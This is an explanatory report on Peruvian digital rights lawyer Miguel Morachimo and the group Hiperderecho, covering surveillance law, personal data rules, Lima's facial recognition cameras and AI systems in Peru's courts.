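# Miguel Morachimo and Hiperderecho on digital rights and AI regulation in Peru

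## Who Miguel Morachimo is and what Hiperderecho does

Miguel Morachimo is a Peruvian lawyer who founded Hiperderecho, a non-profit organisation in Lima that researches and defends human rights in digital settings. He was its executive director until sometime between June 2021 and January 2022. Hiperderecho has since commented in detail on Peru's AI law of July 2023 (Ley 31814), which promotes the use of AI for economic and social development, and on the September 2025 regulation that put it into effect. Morachimo's own legal writing is mostly older and concerns copyright, surveillance and personal data.

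Miguel Morachimo has a law degree from the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru and a master's degree in law, science and technology from Stanford, according to MyData's *Miguel Morachimo*, a speaker biography for an online conference in December 2020. Open AIR's *Miguel Morachimo*, a biography from 2013, lists only the Peruvian degree, so he probably earned the Stanford degree later. By 2013 he was already Hiperderecho's director, wrote for national newspapers and magazines, appeared on television and radio, and had taken part in many consultations in Congress.

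Hiperderecho (2017) says it was founded in 2012 and had joined debates on free expression, copyright, privacy and computer crime by 2017. Copyright was one of the clearest early cases.

### The Pirate Bay's Peruvian address

In early December 2013 The Pirate Bay, a website that helps people find and download films, music and other files, often in breach of copyright, made thepiratebay.pe its main address. Six days later the Copyright Commission of Indecopi, Peru's agency for competition and intellectual property, ordered the Peruvian registrar to cancel the domain. The commission acted on its own initiative and used a precautionary measure, an interim order that an authority can make before deciding a case.

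Morachimo (2014), in *[2013 Assessment] Cybercrime in Peru*, called it perhaps the case that best exposed the weakness of the Peruvian system. He wrote that the commission was content that other countries had prosecuted the site's administrators, and that it did not notify the people affected or let them present their side. He added that there was no news that it had opened an infringement case afterwards.

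Morachimo mainly criticized the Copyright Act, though, because it allowed all of this. The act let an administrative agency suspend or shut down any means the agency believed was being used to infringe copyright, which on the internet could be any website. His argument did not depend on The Pirate Bay being innocent. He concluded that the rule showed "how terribly fragile is our freedom of expression online".

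Interim orders often come before a hearing, since a warning can defeat their purpose. But they ordinarily protect the outcome of a case, and as far as Morachimo could tell, there was no case here. Another Peruvian lawyer, Jorge Córdova Mezarina, examined the measure in a law journal article on online copyright liability, which mainly emphasizes the liability of whoever provides the content.

### How Hiperderecho works

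Much of Hiperderecho's work involves reading bills and writing to the congressional committees that handle them. In early 2021 it sent *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N°06383/2020-CR* (2021), on a bill to make internet providers install filters against sexual exploitation. That June, *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 07661/2020-CR* (2021) addressed a bill to ban fake or anonymous social media accounts. The same month, Morachimo and Dilmar Villena, then the group's legal director, wrote to Congress about a bill on citizens' digital dealings with the state (Morachimo Rodríguez and Villena Fernández Baca, 2021). Among other things, they called for compatibility with as much of the public's hardware and software as possible, without favouring any device or program.

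A later letter, *Comentarios al Proyecto de Ley N° 10880/2024-CR* (2025), comments on a bill to protect children and adolescents online. The bill would have set age limits for phones and social networks and offered several technical means of enforcing them. Hiperderecho welcomed the aim, then tested the means against the principle of proportionality. Peruvian constitutional lawyers apply that test in three steps. A measure that limits a right must be capable of achieving its purpose, there must be no equally effective measure that does less harm, and the benefit must outweigh the remaining harm.

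One of those means was biometric identification, which recognises a person by comparing bodily or behavioural traits with a database. The bill allowed it as a way to confirm a user's age. Hiperderecho agreed that letting users declare their own age is not enough, but it noted that the bill also allowed checks of identity documents and digital certificates, which would serve the purpose without collecting a child's face or fingerprint. By that reasoning, the biometric option fails at the second step, and Hiperderecho asked the committee to delete it. Hiperderecho was also concerned that the bill did not identify the database to be used. If it was the national identity registry's, Hiperderecho thought the registry's central system did not protect such data well enough. It also worried that poorer families could lose out because biometric checks need more expensive phones.

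In Hiperderecho's analysis, other parts of the bill failed at the first step. The bill would have required providers to detect and block virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another server and can hide its origin. Hiperderecho argued that VPNs bypass only parental controls that work through the network, and that controls built into a device or an account are harder to escape. Blocking VPNs could also disconnect teachers who use them legitimately.

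The argument is weaker on the bill's proposed register of children's phones. Hiperderecho called the register unnecessary because the government already ran digital skills and online safety campaigns, which it described as less harmful and equally satisfactory. It gave no evidence that campaigns protect children as well as an enforced limit would, which is the comparison the second step of the test requires. It also argued, more persuasively, that children could still go online over Wi-Fi if the authorities blocked their phones from the mobile network.

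Hiperderecho also recommended that the bill's many other measures go through a proportionality test or a human rights impact assessment, which is a study, done before a measure is implemented, of how it could affect people's rights.

Besides commenting on bills, the group gathers its own evidence. In 2020 it took part in a fellowship run by Internews, a media support organisation, and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance on free expression and privacy that includes companies and civil society groups. The fellowship led to Error404, an online database of streaming sites that Peruvian internet providers had blocked since 2018. The Global Network Initiative described the blocking as illegal in *Hiperderecho Joins GNI’s Civil Society Constituency* (2021). Writing about the research for Hiperderecho in *Error 404* (2020), Carlos Guerrero called football and music the first victims of a "silent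 censorship" that he said would surely spread.

Hiperderecho also works on online violence against women and LGBTIQ+ people. According to *Tecnología como libertad*, a profile on the website of the Latin American women's rights network CLADEM, the group has carried out a diagnostic study of people's digital safety needs and held workshops for teenagers and teachers in several regions. After a 2018 decree, it also worked to inform people that digital sexual harassment is a crime they can report. Its website Tecnoresistencias offers legal, technical and social advice to people who face online violence.

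The group also files information requests with public bodies, submits complaints to authorities, and litigates. It depends at least partly on outside money. Internews financed the 2017 report, and Hiperderecho (2020) thanks Google for supporting a publication on threats to the internet. Google's support is relevant when weighing Hiperderecho's views on rules for technology companies, though it is not evidence that the money changed those views.

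### Statutes, regulations and two authorities

Hiperderecho addresses both Congress and the executive because Peru makes such rules in two stages. Congress first passes a statute (*ley*) that sets general principles and duties. The executive then issues a regulation (*reglamento*) that supplies definitions, procedures and deadlines. The regulation is usually a supreme decree, which the president and the responsible ministers sign. It needs no vote in Congress, but under the constitution it may not contradict or distort the statute.

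Peru enacted its AI law in July 2023. The government then proposed a draft regulation, and Hiperderecho commented on it in May 2024. The government published the final text, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, on 9 September 2025. Because the law came first, comments on the draft could change only how the state carries it out. Anyone who objects to the law's basic approach has to persuade Congress.

The Digital Government Secretariat (Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital), an office under the Council of Ministers, oversees Peru's AI law. It also runs its own programmes, including the online safety campaigns that Hiperderecho recommended to Congress in 2025, and compiles the *Catálogo de aplicaciones con inteligencia artificial en el Estado peruano*, a list of AI applications in public bodies. The list includes a virtual assistant that the migration authority has used since May 2024 and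 an Education Ministry system that predicts pupils' performance so that schools can step in early. The ministry introduced that system in March 2023, some months before Peru had an AI law.

The Data Protection Authority enforces a different statute, the personal data law, and can sanction those who break it. If a public body unlawfully uses people's data to run an AI system, the Data Protection Authority handles that breach, regardless of how the Secretariat judges the system under the AI law.

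### The change of director

Morachimo was still executive director in May 2021, when Hiperderecho joined the Global Network Initiative and he spoke on its behalf. He said its research examined "local barriers for accessing and using technology", with particular attention to disadvantaged groups. The letter to Congress that he signed with Villena in June 2021 is the latest firm evidence that he held the post.

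Dilmar Villena Fernández Baca's online CV lists the positions of legal director of Hiperderecho until December 2021 and executive director from January 2022. Villena's signature on the 2025 letter to Congress confirms the executive director role but not when it began. No announcement by Hiperderecho has been found, so the exact date of Morachimo's departure and the reasons for it remain unknown.

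It is also unclear what he did next. The editors of the University of Lima's law journal Ius et Praxis list Morachimo as a reviewer affiliated with the Pontifical Catholic University. Reviewing is occasional work, so the listing does not show that he took a new post.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Hiperderecho begins work |
| December 2013 | Indecopi orders the cancellation of thepiratebay.pe |
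| 2015 | Morachimo's report on state surveillance appears |
| June 2021 | Morachimo signs a letter to Congress as executive director |
| January 2022 | Villena becomes executive director, by Villena's own account |
| July 2023 | Peru adopts the AI law |
| May 2024 | Hiperderecho comments on the draft regulation |
| September 2025 | The government publishes the final regulation |

Going by these dates, Villena had led Hiperderecho for about a year and a half when Peru adopted the AI law, and for more than three and a half years when the regulation appeared. Hiperderecho's earlier *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 2775/2022-CR* (2022) concerns a bill with the same title as the AI law. It is dated 25 January 2022, probably a slip for 2023, since the ending "2022-CR" belongs to bills from the parliamentary year that began in July 2022. Even on the printed date, Villena, not Morachimo,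 would already have been executive director.

Villena joined Hiperderecho in October 2019 and worked under Morachimo for at least a year and a half. The two directors also wrote an article together, on whether the emails and messages of public officials count as public information, for an issue of the student-edited law journal Advocatus' *Derecho en el siglo XXI*. Some of Morachimo's habits of argument probably remained at the organisation after he left, but we can't infer from them whether he would agree with a particular proposal about AI, and a founder who has left has no duty to correct former colleagues in public. Hiperderecho's positions on the AI law and its regulation are therefore those of the organisation and the people who signed them.

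No statement on AI under Morachimo's own name has surfaced, from before 2022 or after. The issue of *Advocatus* that carried his article with Villena also included a long piece on AI and the law by Alejandro Morales Cáceres. Morachimo spoke to the press often, so he may well have discussed AI in an interview or column that is now hard to trace.

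## Morachimo's legal analysis of surveillance and personal data

Morachimo set out his views on state surveillance most fully in a December 2015 study, *Vigilancia Estatal de las Comunicaciones y Derechos Fundamentales en Perú*, where he examined whether Peru's rules on monitoring private communications comply with the constitution and human rights treaties (Morachimo, 2015). The study was part of a project that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, ran in eight Latin American countries. Katitza Rodríguez, EFF's international rights director, reviewed the study's substance.

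Surveillance was already a political issue in Peru. Early that year the press reported that the national intelligence agency had been gathering information on opposition politicians. The government closed the agency for 180 days to reorganise it, and Congress censured the cabinet for the first time in more than 52 years.

### The 2015 study

For Morachimo, surveillance included any measure, lawful or not, that gives an authority access to information about private communications. This information includes the content of a call and its metadata, such as who called whom, when, for how long and from where. He relied on *Escher v. Brazil* (2009), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the right to privacy can extend beyond content, and on Peru's Constitutional Court, which adopted that reading in 2010.

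He then compared Peruvian law with thirteen principles that civil society groups, led by EFF, Access and Privacy International, had drawn from human rights treaties. They cover the grounds for surveillance, such as necessity and proportionality, and the controls on it, such as an independent judge, notice to the person affected, and public information on how the state uses its powers. The principles are not law, and EFF, one of their leading sponsors, was also a partner in the study. Morachimo's criticisms are therefore strongest where the constitution supports them.

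The table shows how the main procedures stood in December 2015, by Morachimo's account.

| | Criminal investigation | Intelligence | Police access to phone location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Fifteen listed crimes | Any objective of intelligence work | Flagrant crimes with sentences above four years |
| Who authorises | A judge, at a prosecutor's request | One of two specially appointed judges | No one outside the police; a judge reviews afterwards |
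| Urgent cases | A prosecutor may act first in some terrorism, drug and kidnapping cases | The agency's director may act first | Same procedure |
| Notice to the person | Afterwards, with exceptions | None | None |
| Duty to publish statistics | None | None | None |

Morachimo rated the rules on criminal procedure best. The intelligence rules allowed "special procedures" for obtaining information without listing them, and classified everything about them as secret. Morachimo recommended that the law define these procedures, set deadlines for destroying the information, and state when the intelligence agency may share it with other countries. He also wanted Congress's intelligence committee to have more autonomy and to report how many procedures it reviews. His most urgent recommendation was to require a judge's order before the police can locate a phone.

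Another recommendation was that the police and the courts regularly publish how many surveillance requests they handle. Morachimo acknowledged that there was no way to tell how closely the authorities followed the rules. The law allows the police to track a phone before a judge has seen the request, but legal analysis can't show how often they do so.

### Locating a phone without a judge's order

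The police gained this power in July 2015 through Legislative Decree 1182. A legislative decree has the force of a statute, but the executive issues it under powers delegated by Congress. The police could use the power only if three conditions were met: the crime was flagrant (they caught someone in the act or shortly afterwards), it carried a sentence of more than four years, and the location data were necessary to the investigation.

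The phone company had to give the police real-time access as soon as they asked. The police then had 24 hours to justify the request to a prosecutor, who had 24 hours to ask a judge to validate it, and the judge had another 24 hours to decide. Up to 72 hours could therefore pass before a judge ruled on whether the conditions had been met.

Peru's constitution requires a judge's reasoned order to open, seize, intercept or intervene in communications, telecommunications "or their instruments". The government got around this by treating location as separate from communication. Guerrero and Morachimo (2016), in *¿Por qué derogar el Decreto Legislativo 1182?*, replied that a phone produces location data by connecting to the network, so the data is part of the communication process, like the time or length of a call. They added that the decree undermined its own premise, because it sent the data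 to a judge for validation while denying that the data needed a judge's protection.

Their reading is plausible, but the case law they cited does not settle the matter. Two of the passages they attributed to the Constitutional Court come from individual judges' opinions. The 2010 judgment is the court's own and covers "any other element" of the communication process, but its examples, such as the numbers dialled and the length of calls, do not include a phone's location.

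The government's other justification was flagrancy. The constitution lets the police arrest someone or enter a home without a warrant when a crime is flagrant, but it contains no such exception for communications. Guerrero and Morachimo argued that even if the drafters could not have foreseen real-time phone location, they could have foreseen the tapping of a landline during a flagrant crime, and they still made no exception. This is a good argument about tapping but a less decisive one about location data, which does not reveal what anyone said.

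According to Guerrero and Morachimo, the government argued in the memorandum accompanying the decree that public safety required it, because criminals were using mobile phones more and the police had no legal framework for responding. The authors pointed out that since 2014 prosecutors had been able to ask a judge for a phone's location under article 230 of the Criminal Procedure Code. The government's crime tables did not separate out offences that involved phones, and it gave no evidence that refused requests had frustrated police operations. The authors also noted that only 38.5% of police stations had an adequate internet connection of their own, which shows that the police had other needs but not that location data would be useless to them.

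Speed is a better argument for the decree, since a few hours can matter in a kidnapping. In an undated press note, the Congreso de la República makes a similar case for a further amendment, which a committee approved unanimously, saying it would remove red tape that delays the police in cases such as extortion. Morachimo's study described a possible compromise, a September 2015 bill that would have kept the decree's three conditions but required the duty judge to decide within 24 hours, by telephone or email if necessary. Even 24 hours may be too long in a kidnapping, but criminal procedure already allowed a prosecutor to act first in some such emergencies and a judge to review the decision afterwards. A similar exception would be much narrower than the decree.

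### Three years of records

The decree also obliged telecommunications companies to keep data "derived from telecommunications" for three years. The first year's data had to be available online in real time, and older data within seven days. The police needed a court order for both, so the objection here was to the collection itself, which covered every user, including those under no suspicion.

Companies already kept billing records for three years so that the telecommunications regulator could supervise them. Guerrero and Morachimo argued that the decree's data retention duty was far wider because it did not define the data, which could include internet traffic and movements as well as calls. They cited the European Union's data retention directive, which the EU's court had struck down for lacking adequate limits. That ruling does not bind Peru, but the comparison is apt because the Peruvian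 decree also did not distinguish between users or give special protection to people with a duty of professional secrecy.

### What Congress did with the location power

Congress later widened the power. In August 2020 Hiperderecho sent the defence committee *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 05091/2020-CR* (2020), about a bill to amend the decree. In July 2021 Congreso de la República's *Ley Nº 31284, Ley que modifica el Decreto Legislativo 1182* (2021) amended the same provisions. It extended police access from flagrant crimes to preliminary investigations of a long list of offences, including crimes against property, the type Peruvians report most. It also gave companies up to 24 hours to answer a request.

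This change weakens both original justifications. A preliminary investigation need not involve a flagrant crime, so the comparison with arrests and home searches no longer holds. And if the police can wait 24 hours for a company's answer, they could often wait as long for a judge's decision.

In April 2025, Congreso de la República's *Ley Nº 32303, Ley que modifica el Decreto Legislativo 1182* (2025) tightened one condition by requiring that location data be indispensable to the investigation, rather than just necessary, as the decree had required. Someone must also authorise access "with due guarantees", but the law does not say who. A court could read that as requiring a judge, while the police could read it as allowing a senior officer to approve access. Morachimo's main recommendation had been to make this clear.

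### Consent and automated decisions

Morachimo's study cites Peru's general personal data law, Ley 29733 (2011), as a further safeguard for communications because article 13 repeats the requirement for a judge's order unless the owner agrees. Under the same article, personal data obtained in breach of this rule has no legal effect. But most of the law concerns the ordinary use of data by companies and public bodies.

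Processing personal data generally requires consent, which must be prior, informed, express and unequivocal. Exceptions include data that a public body needs for its functions, data necessary for a contract with the person, and credit information within legal limits. Sensitive data have stronger protection and generally require written consent. They include data on health, ethnic origin, political and religious convictions, and income, as well as biometric data that identify someone.

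Article 23 gives people a right to what the law calls objective treatment, which means not being subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it rests solely on data processing meant to evaluate their personality or conduct. The right does not apply to decisions made while negotiating, concluding or performing a contract, or to evaluations for joining a public body. Even in these cases, the person must be able to defend their point of view.

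Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan online. The lender's software turns her income and repayment history into a score and refuses her without any employee looking at the application. The refusal affects her significantly and rests only on an evaluation of her data, so article 23 covers it. But she was negotiating a contract, so the first exception applies and the lender may let the software decide.

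She can still present her case, for instance by showing that she paid a debt the lender lists as unpaid, and she can use her separate rights to see and correct her data. Article 23 does not expressly entitle her to an explanation of the score or a new decision by a person. If similar software had refused her a welfare payment, she could have objected to the automated decision itself, because there would have been no contract. The word "solely" is also unclear, because the article does not say how closely an employee must examine a score before the decision counts as human.

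The law's current regulation, Supreme Decree 016-2024-JUS, took effect in March 2025 and replaced one from 2013. It extended the rules to some foreign companies that serve people in Peru, required organisations to report certain data breaches, and made some of them appoint a data protection officer. It could not abolish the contract exception, which is in the statute, so removing that exception would require Congress to change the law.

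Her right also arises only after the lender has decided, which is late if the fault lies in how the system was built. In *La inteligencia artificial en el Perú*, Espinoza Montero (2026) follows personal data through each stage of an AI system's life and recommends impact assessments and algorithm audits to prevent discrimination and bias. Espinoza Montero, a lawyer in private practice, nevertheless prefers flexible principles and technical standards to rigid regulation.

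No signed statement by Morachimo on article 23 or automated decisions has been found. MyData lists him for a session on 11 December 2020 about Latin American views of "operators", services that help people manage how their personal data is used. What he said there is unknown.

### Spyware and the rules in 2026

In 2015 Morachimo mentioned spyware only briefly, as one of several surveillance techniques. Hiperderecho has since published a full report on it, *Poder público sin habilitación constitucional* (Villena Fernández Baca, 2026), which examines whether the Peruvian state could ever use spyware constitutionally. Villena defines spyware by what it can do, regardless of how its seller describes it. It gives an operator hidden access to a device, including messages, photographs, passwords, location, and potentially the camera and microphone. Pegasus, the best-known example, can infect a phone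 without the owner clicking on anything.

Villena starts from the same constitutional article as Morachimo and concludes that any use of spyware without a prior judicial order is inadmissible. Only two existing procedures could supply such an order, article 230 of the Criminal Procedure Code and the special intelligence procedure, and Villena finds both inadequate. The most convincing objection to article 230 is that it authorises intercepting communications and locating phones, not controlling a whole device, so reading it more broadly would restrict rights by analogy. Villena also objects that the article covers any crime with a sentence above four years and sets no technical rules to stop spyware from altering evidence on the device.

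Some details have improved since 2015, when a judge could extend a sixty-day interception repeatedly. Villena describes a limit of one extension of equal length. (The Congreso de la República amended article 230, among many others, in *Ley Nº 32130, Ley que modifica el Código Procesal Penal* (2024).) The intelligence rules have changed less. Villena, like Morachimo, finds that they allow special procedures for almost any intelligence objective and keep the whole process secret.

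Villena therefore calls for a moratorium on the sale, transfer, purchase and use of spyware, with a public inventory of any tools the state already has. The legal argument does not depend on proof that a Peruvian agency owns spyware. If Peru ever allowed it, Villena would require a specific statute debated by Congress, not a legislative decree like the one that gave the police their power to obtain location data. Congress still delegates lawmaking in this field. Its *Ley 32527* lets the executive legislate on searches of computer equipment in flagrant cases of extortion, contract killing and kidnapping.

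The proposed safeguards are less clear about whom the state may target. Villena calls for an "absolute prohibition" on using spyware against journalists, defence lawyers, political opponents and several other groups, but then allows an exception for very serious crimes unrelated to their work. Legislators would have to choose between an absolute ban and one with this exception.

More than ten years after Morachimo asked for surveillance statistics, Villena is asking for similar figures on spyware, including refusals. Recent law has moved towards secrecy. *Decreto Legislativo que incorpora el artículo 26-A en la Ley Nº 31061* (2026), published in the official gazette El Peruano in February, restricts access to information about crime-fighting operations during states of emergency. Officials may now have another reason to withhold annual totals, even though these would not expose any particular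 operation.

Villena also includes facial recognition among the state's methods of surveillance. Morachimo's study did not cover this technology, but Hiperderecho had challenged it in a 2023 complaint over Lima's cameras. Villena argues that an ordinary security camera can serve a limited purpose, but that connecting many of them to facial recognition and police databases can create a system for following people across a city.

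## What Hiperderecho found about AI in Peruvian public bodies

Hiperderecho's work on facial recognition began with the identity data the Peruvian state already held. In *Identidad Biométrica en Perú*, Guerrero and Borgioli (2018) described how the national identity registry checks people's fingerprints for other public bodies, banks and notaries. By 2011 the registry covered almost 99% of the population.

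The authors had expected the main threat to people's rights to come from how the state had built this system. They came to think that the registry respected international privacy standards, at least on paper, and that the danger came from politicians and agencies that wanted to use its data to fight crime. Since 2017, for example, people had needed to give a fingerprint to buy a mobile phone line. Another rule required businesses open to the public to install security cameras. Guerrero and Borgioli warned that the next step would be to use such cameras to identify people in real time, although the registry had never planned for this.

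In April 2018 Hiperderecho also discovered a serious security flaw in an application that the registry had built for the Health Ministry. Anyone could obtain any Peruvian's identity card photograph by changing the identity number in a web address, so an outsider could have downloaded millions of them. The government blocked access within 48 hours of Hiperderecho's report. A facial recognition system needs this kind of collection, in which each photograph is linked to a known person, and people can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password.

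### Cameras in Lima's districts

In a 2019 post, *Cámaras con reconocimiento facial en Lima*, the international digital rights organisation Access Now reported that three districts of the capital had begun to introduce facial recognition cameras without consulting residents. Access Now and Hiperderecho, which Morachimo still directed, filed information requests about the cameras.

In April and May 2021, Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights groups, mapped government use of facial recognition in nine countries. Villena gathered the data for Hiperderecho. Venturini and Garay presented the results in *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*. Of the 38 initiatives, only one was in Peru, in Gamarra, a large shopping area in Lima, where work on the system had been under way since 2019.

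The researchers relied on information requests, interviews, web searches and enquiries to journalists and activists. Venturini and Garay did not claim that their list was complete, so Access Now's report of three districts could still be right even though the list has only one Peruvian entry. Chile has ten entries but may not have used the technology ten times as much as Peru.

The Gamarra arrangement was unusual. A Peruvian company, Desarrollos Terrestres, had signed agreements with several district municipalities in Lima to install cameras and provide a monitoring system. In return, the municipality would make it easier to install telecommunications networks in the district. Because the municipality didn't pay money for the system, someone searching public purchasing records could easily miss it.

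Across the region, the researchers found a legal basis for only 14 of the 38 initiatives, and most of those rules were about something else, such as ordinary security cameras. Three initiatives had or planned some form of external audit. Venturini and Garay, who worked for the regional group Derechos Digitales, oppose facial recognition, which their subtitle calls "perverse". Their counts are still useful, since a reader who supports the technology could also want a legal basis and an audit.

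### The complaint against the Municipality of Lima

On 23 June 2023, Rafael López Aliaga, the mayor of Lima, posted a TikTok video of city cameras recognising faces. The press reported that the municipality had connected its cameras to an AI system to identify the criminals most wanted by the police. On 3 July the municipality posted the same video on Twitter, and the next day Hiperderecho filed a complaint, signed by Villena, with the Data Protection Authority. The complaint relied on the personal data law (Ley 29733), not on the AI law, which Peru adopted that month.

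The law firm Iriarte & Asociados had already asked the municipality for the system's security protocols, software audits, contracts, legal and technical opinions, database registration and rules of use. According to the firm, the municipality replied that it had none of these, only an "agreement of intention" that the mayor had signed with América Móvil Perú, the telecommunications operator known as Claro. The complaint gives the city's position only second-hand.

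Hiperderecho inferred that the city had put facial recognition into operation without any rules for handling personal data. But Claro might only have been running a trial, or the mayor might have overstated what the city had. The scale is also uncertain. The complaint refers to nine cameras with facial recognition, while the headline of a television report it cites mentions 4,300 cameras. Even a trial would have needed a legal basis for processing personal data if it scanned people in the street.

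The complaint explains why such a system affects more people than those it is looking for. The system stores a list of biometric data extracted from photographs of wanted people and linked to their names. Cameras then capture the faces of passers-by, and the software compares each face with the list in real time. Hiperderecho argued that checking everyone in view, including people not suspected of anything, undermines the presumption of innocence. This argument applies even if the system makes no mistakes. Hiperderecho added that nobody had explained who supplied the list of faces or where it was kept.

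Hiperderecho argued that Lima had neither the written consent generally required to use biometric data nor a law authorising their use for important reasons of public interest. A city can't realistically collect written consent from everyone who walks past a camera, so the dispute is about whether Lima has legal authority to use the data without it.

Lima had a possible defence in the data law, which, as Guerrero and Borgioli had pointed out in 2018, makes an exception for data that public bodies process for public security as part of their functions. Hiperderecho's best answer was a September 2022 statement by the Data Protection Authority that municipalities may use video surveillance to protect public safety but may not, on their own account, use biometric data to identify people. The authority said that only the police and prosecutors may do that, case by case. According to an official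 memorandum, eleven advisory opinions supported the statement.

This is strong evidence of how the authority understood the law less than a year before it received the complaint, although a general statement is not a ruling on Lima's cameras. If the authority applied that reading to the complaint, the municipality would have to stop identifying people, but the police could still do so. Restricting the police too would require a broader rule, such as the ban on biometric recognition in public spaces that Hiperderecho has proposed.

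The complaint also alleged that the city had not documented the purpose of the processing, its security measures, the duties of the camera operators, or how it would delete images. According to the complaint, the city had not properly informed people or given them a way to exercise their rights over their data either. Most of these points depend on the law firm's account of what the municipality lacked, but Hiperderecho itself searched the national register of personal databases and found no entry for the biometric data used with the cameras. Failing to register a database is a serious infringement under the data law.

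Hiperderecho asked the authority to admit and process the complaint, but did not ask for an order to switch off the cameras in the meantime. The breaches it listed are its allegations, not findings by the authority.

Derechos Digitales later reported a Peruvian case involving facial recognition and protesters. Using the technology at protests is particularly sensitive because the people it identifies may have done nothing except express a political opinion. Hiperderecho had earlier interviewed activists who protested against Manuel Merino's brief presidency, and some said they felt watched or had received threats. Those interviews are evidence of fear, which can itself keep people from protesting, but they don't show that facial recognition was used.

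### AI in the courts

Hiperderecho's most detailed evidence about AI in a public body concerns the judiciary. *¿Hacia dónde vamos con la justicIA?* (León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo, 2025) examines six systems that Peruvian courts had announced as AI. A fund run by Derechos Digitales paid for the research. The researchers used replies to information requests, contracts, court resolutions, press releases, and what project staff said in interviews and at public events. With these sources, they could reconstruct each project's history but not test the software.

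| System and starting year | Court | Main task | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucuy Ricuy (2021) | Eight judicial districts | Speed up protection orders in gender violence cases | Abandoned before completion |
| Justo (2022) | Thirteen judicial districts | Draft orders closing gender violence cases when a party has died | Suspended |
| Amauta.Pro (2023) | Lima Norte | Draft protection orders | In production since September 2024 |
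| Curia (2025) | A chamber of the Supreme Court | Draft rulings | Unclear |
| Iudex IA (2025) | Lima | Assess new civil claims and draft a first order | Pilot |
| Mikuna IA (2025) | Lima | Draft orders admitting family support claims | Pilot |

The judiciary paid almost 490,000 soles for Tucuy Ricuy, an AI project that failed. It had approved a plan of less than seven pages that did not define what the system would do. In October 2021 it hired an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, the only bidder, for about 1.4 million soles. The contract set a target of at least 85% accuracy, but the work plan had no testing stage. The laboratory completed two of the eight agreed deliverables before a disagreement over the third, and the parties ended the contract in August 2022. A month after work had stopped, the court in Callao asked to use the system, apparently believing that it was finished.

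Justo did go into use. It looked up the people in a case in the national identity registry, and if one of them had died, it filled in a template for an order closing the case. A judge then reviewed and signed the order. If the dead person was the victim, Justo used a separate template that kept the protection measures in place. This sounds more like ordinary automation than AI, and by calling it AI, the courts may make their technology seem more advanced than it is.

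According to an internal 2023 report, Justo had processed 68,834 files in Lima and 100,724 in Arequipa, and more than 95% of its drafts in each court were "effective". León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo do not explain what counted as effective. In late 2022 the judiciary's IT department had recommended suspending the project because the registry's information about deaths was unreliable, which could have led judges to close cases on false grounds. The department later approved the project but repeated its concern about the data.

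Amauta.Pro is used for more delicate decisions. It takes information from police documents, identifies the type of violence and the victim's level of risk, and drafts a protection order from one of five templates. The president of the Lima Norte court said the software took 40 seconds to produce a draft that normally took two to three hours. The project's coordinator said an employee who used to prepare two drafts a day could now prepare four an hour, including about 15 minutes to review each one. Review therefore takes up nearly all of the employee's time, so the quality of the orders depends heavily on it. Neither figure measures how often the software misjudged a victim's risk.

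In one well-documented harm, the court showed a real complainant's name, address, identity number and telephone number, along with the violence she had reported, at a public demonstration of Amauta.Pro in September 2024. This happened because court staff had failed to anonymise the case before presenting it, not because of a flaw in the software.

The newer projects raised questions about who was in charge. The judiciary's general management objected that the Supreme Court chamber behind Curia had no authority to create the project's committee, and that Curia was not in the institution's digital plan. The chamber went on to present Curia in March 2025, and the judiciary's executive council continued to support it despite the objections. A private company, Timix, supplied Iudex IA and Mikuna IA, apparently at no cost to the state. The formal plan for Iudex IA was approved the day after its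 public launch and allowed one day for implementation.

According to an internal report from the Lima court, some judges were using ChatGPT, Perplexity and Bing to draft orders, including protection measures for victims of violence, before they had an official tool. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo found this especially worrying because the judiciary had no ethical or procedural guidelines for it. They found no central plan for AI in the courts, no tool for monitoring the projects, and no public protocol for human review. Four of the six systems dealt with gender violence or family support, so mistakes would disproportionately affect women and children. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo also noted that admitting claims faster could just move the delay to a later stage of the case.

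They also warned that people might already be subject to automated decisions without safeguards, which would violate their right to due process. The evidence on the six systems supports a narrower concern. The courts say the software prepares drafts and a judge signs them, but without a protocol, outsiders cannot tell whether judges read the drafts carefully or sign whatever the software produces.

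The judiciary also had no datasets on the national open data portal, which makes it harder for outside researchers to check its results. Weak data management is common across the Peruvian state. In a separate 2025 study of state data, León Pacheco reported an average score of 1.88 out of 5 for data maturity, a measure of how well organisations manage and use their data. In July 2025, 96 of 378 public entities had no account on the open data platform.

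### Secrecy and the limits of information requests

All of this research depends on what officials are willing to disclose. *Vigilados en secreto* (León Pacheco, 2025) records what happened when Hiperderecho asked about surveillance, the subject on which officials have the most legal grounds for refusing.

One request again concerned the Municipality of Lima, which created a municipal intelligence group in early 2025 to respond to extortion. The mayor said publicly that the group intercepted suspected criminals' phone lines, which no law allows a municipality to do. In its reply to Hiperderecho, however, the municipality described the group as seven contractors who took calls from the public and passed reports of extortion and contract killing to the police. By April 2025 the group had received 1,307 calls, 164 of them from victims of extortion.

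Hiperderecho also asked what software or devices the city had bought for the group, whose head had said it used a program to identify extortionists. The municipality answered only "No corresponde informar", roughly "not applicable to report". That could mean the city had bought nothing, that the purchases were secret, or that it did not want to answer.

Other bodies also withheld information. Hiperderecho asked the Interior Ministry what technology it had bought or planned to buy with a transfer of 14 million soles for fighting crime. An official replied that the information "could" fall under an exception for classified material. Peru's transparency rules require a body that withholds secret or reserved information to produce the resolution that classified it, but the ministry produced none. The national intelligence agency had even refused to name the people responsible for its complaints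 book. Hiperderecho appealed against the answers from Lima and the ministry, and both appeals were pending when León Pacheco finished the report in August 2025.

Refusals are good evidence of poor transparency but weak evidence of what an agency owns. León Pacheco searched the public procurement system for terms such as "videovigilancia" and "biometría" linked to the ministry's funds, found nothing, and suggested that the purchases might have bypassed normal procedures. Elsewhere in the report she treats it as clear that agencies are buying surveillance equipment through secret direct contracts. Press reports of such purchases make this plausible. But Gamarra's cameras, Lima's agreement with Claro and the courts' arrangement with Timix suggest that public bodies can also obtain technology without buying it, so there would be no purchase record, not even a secret one.

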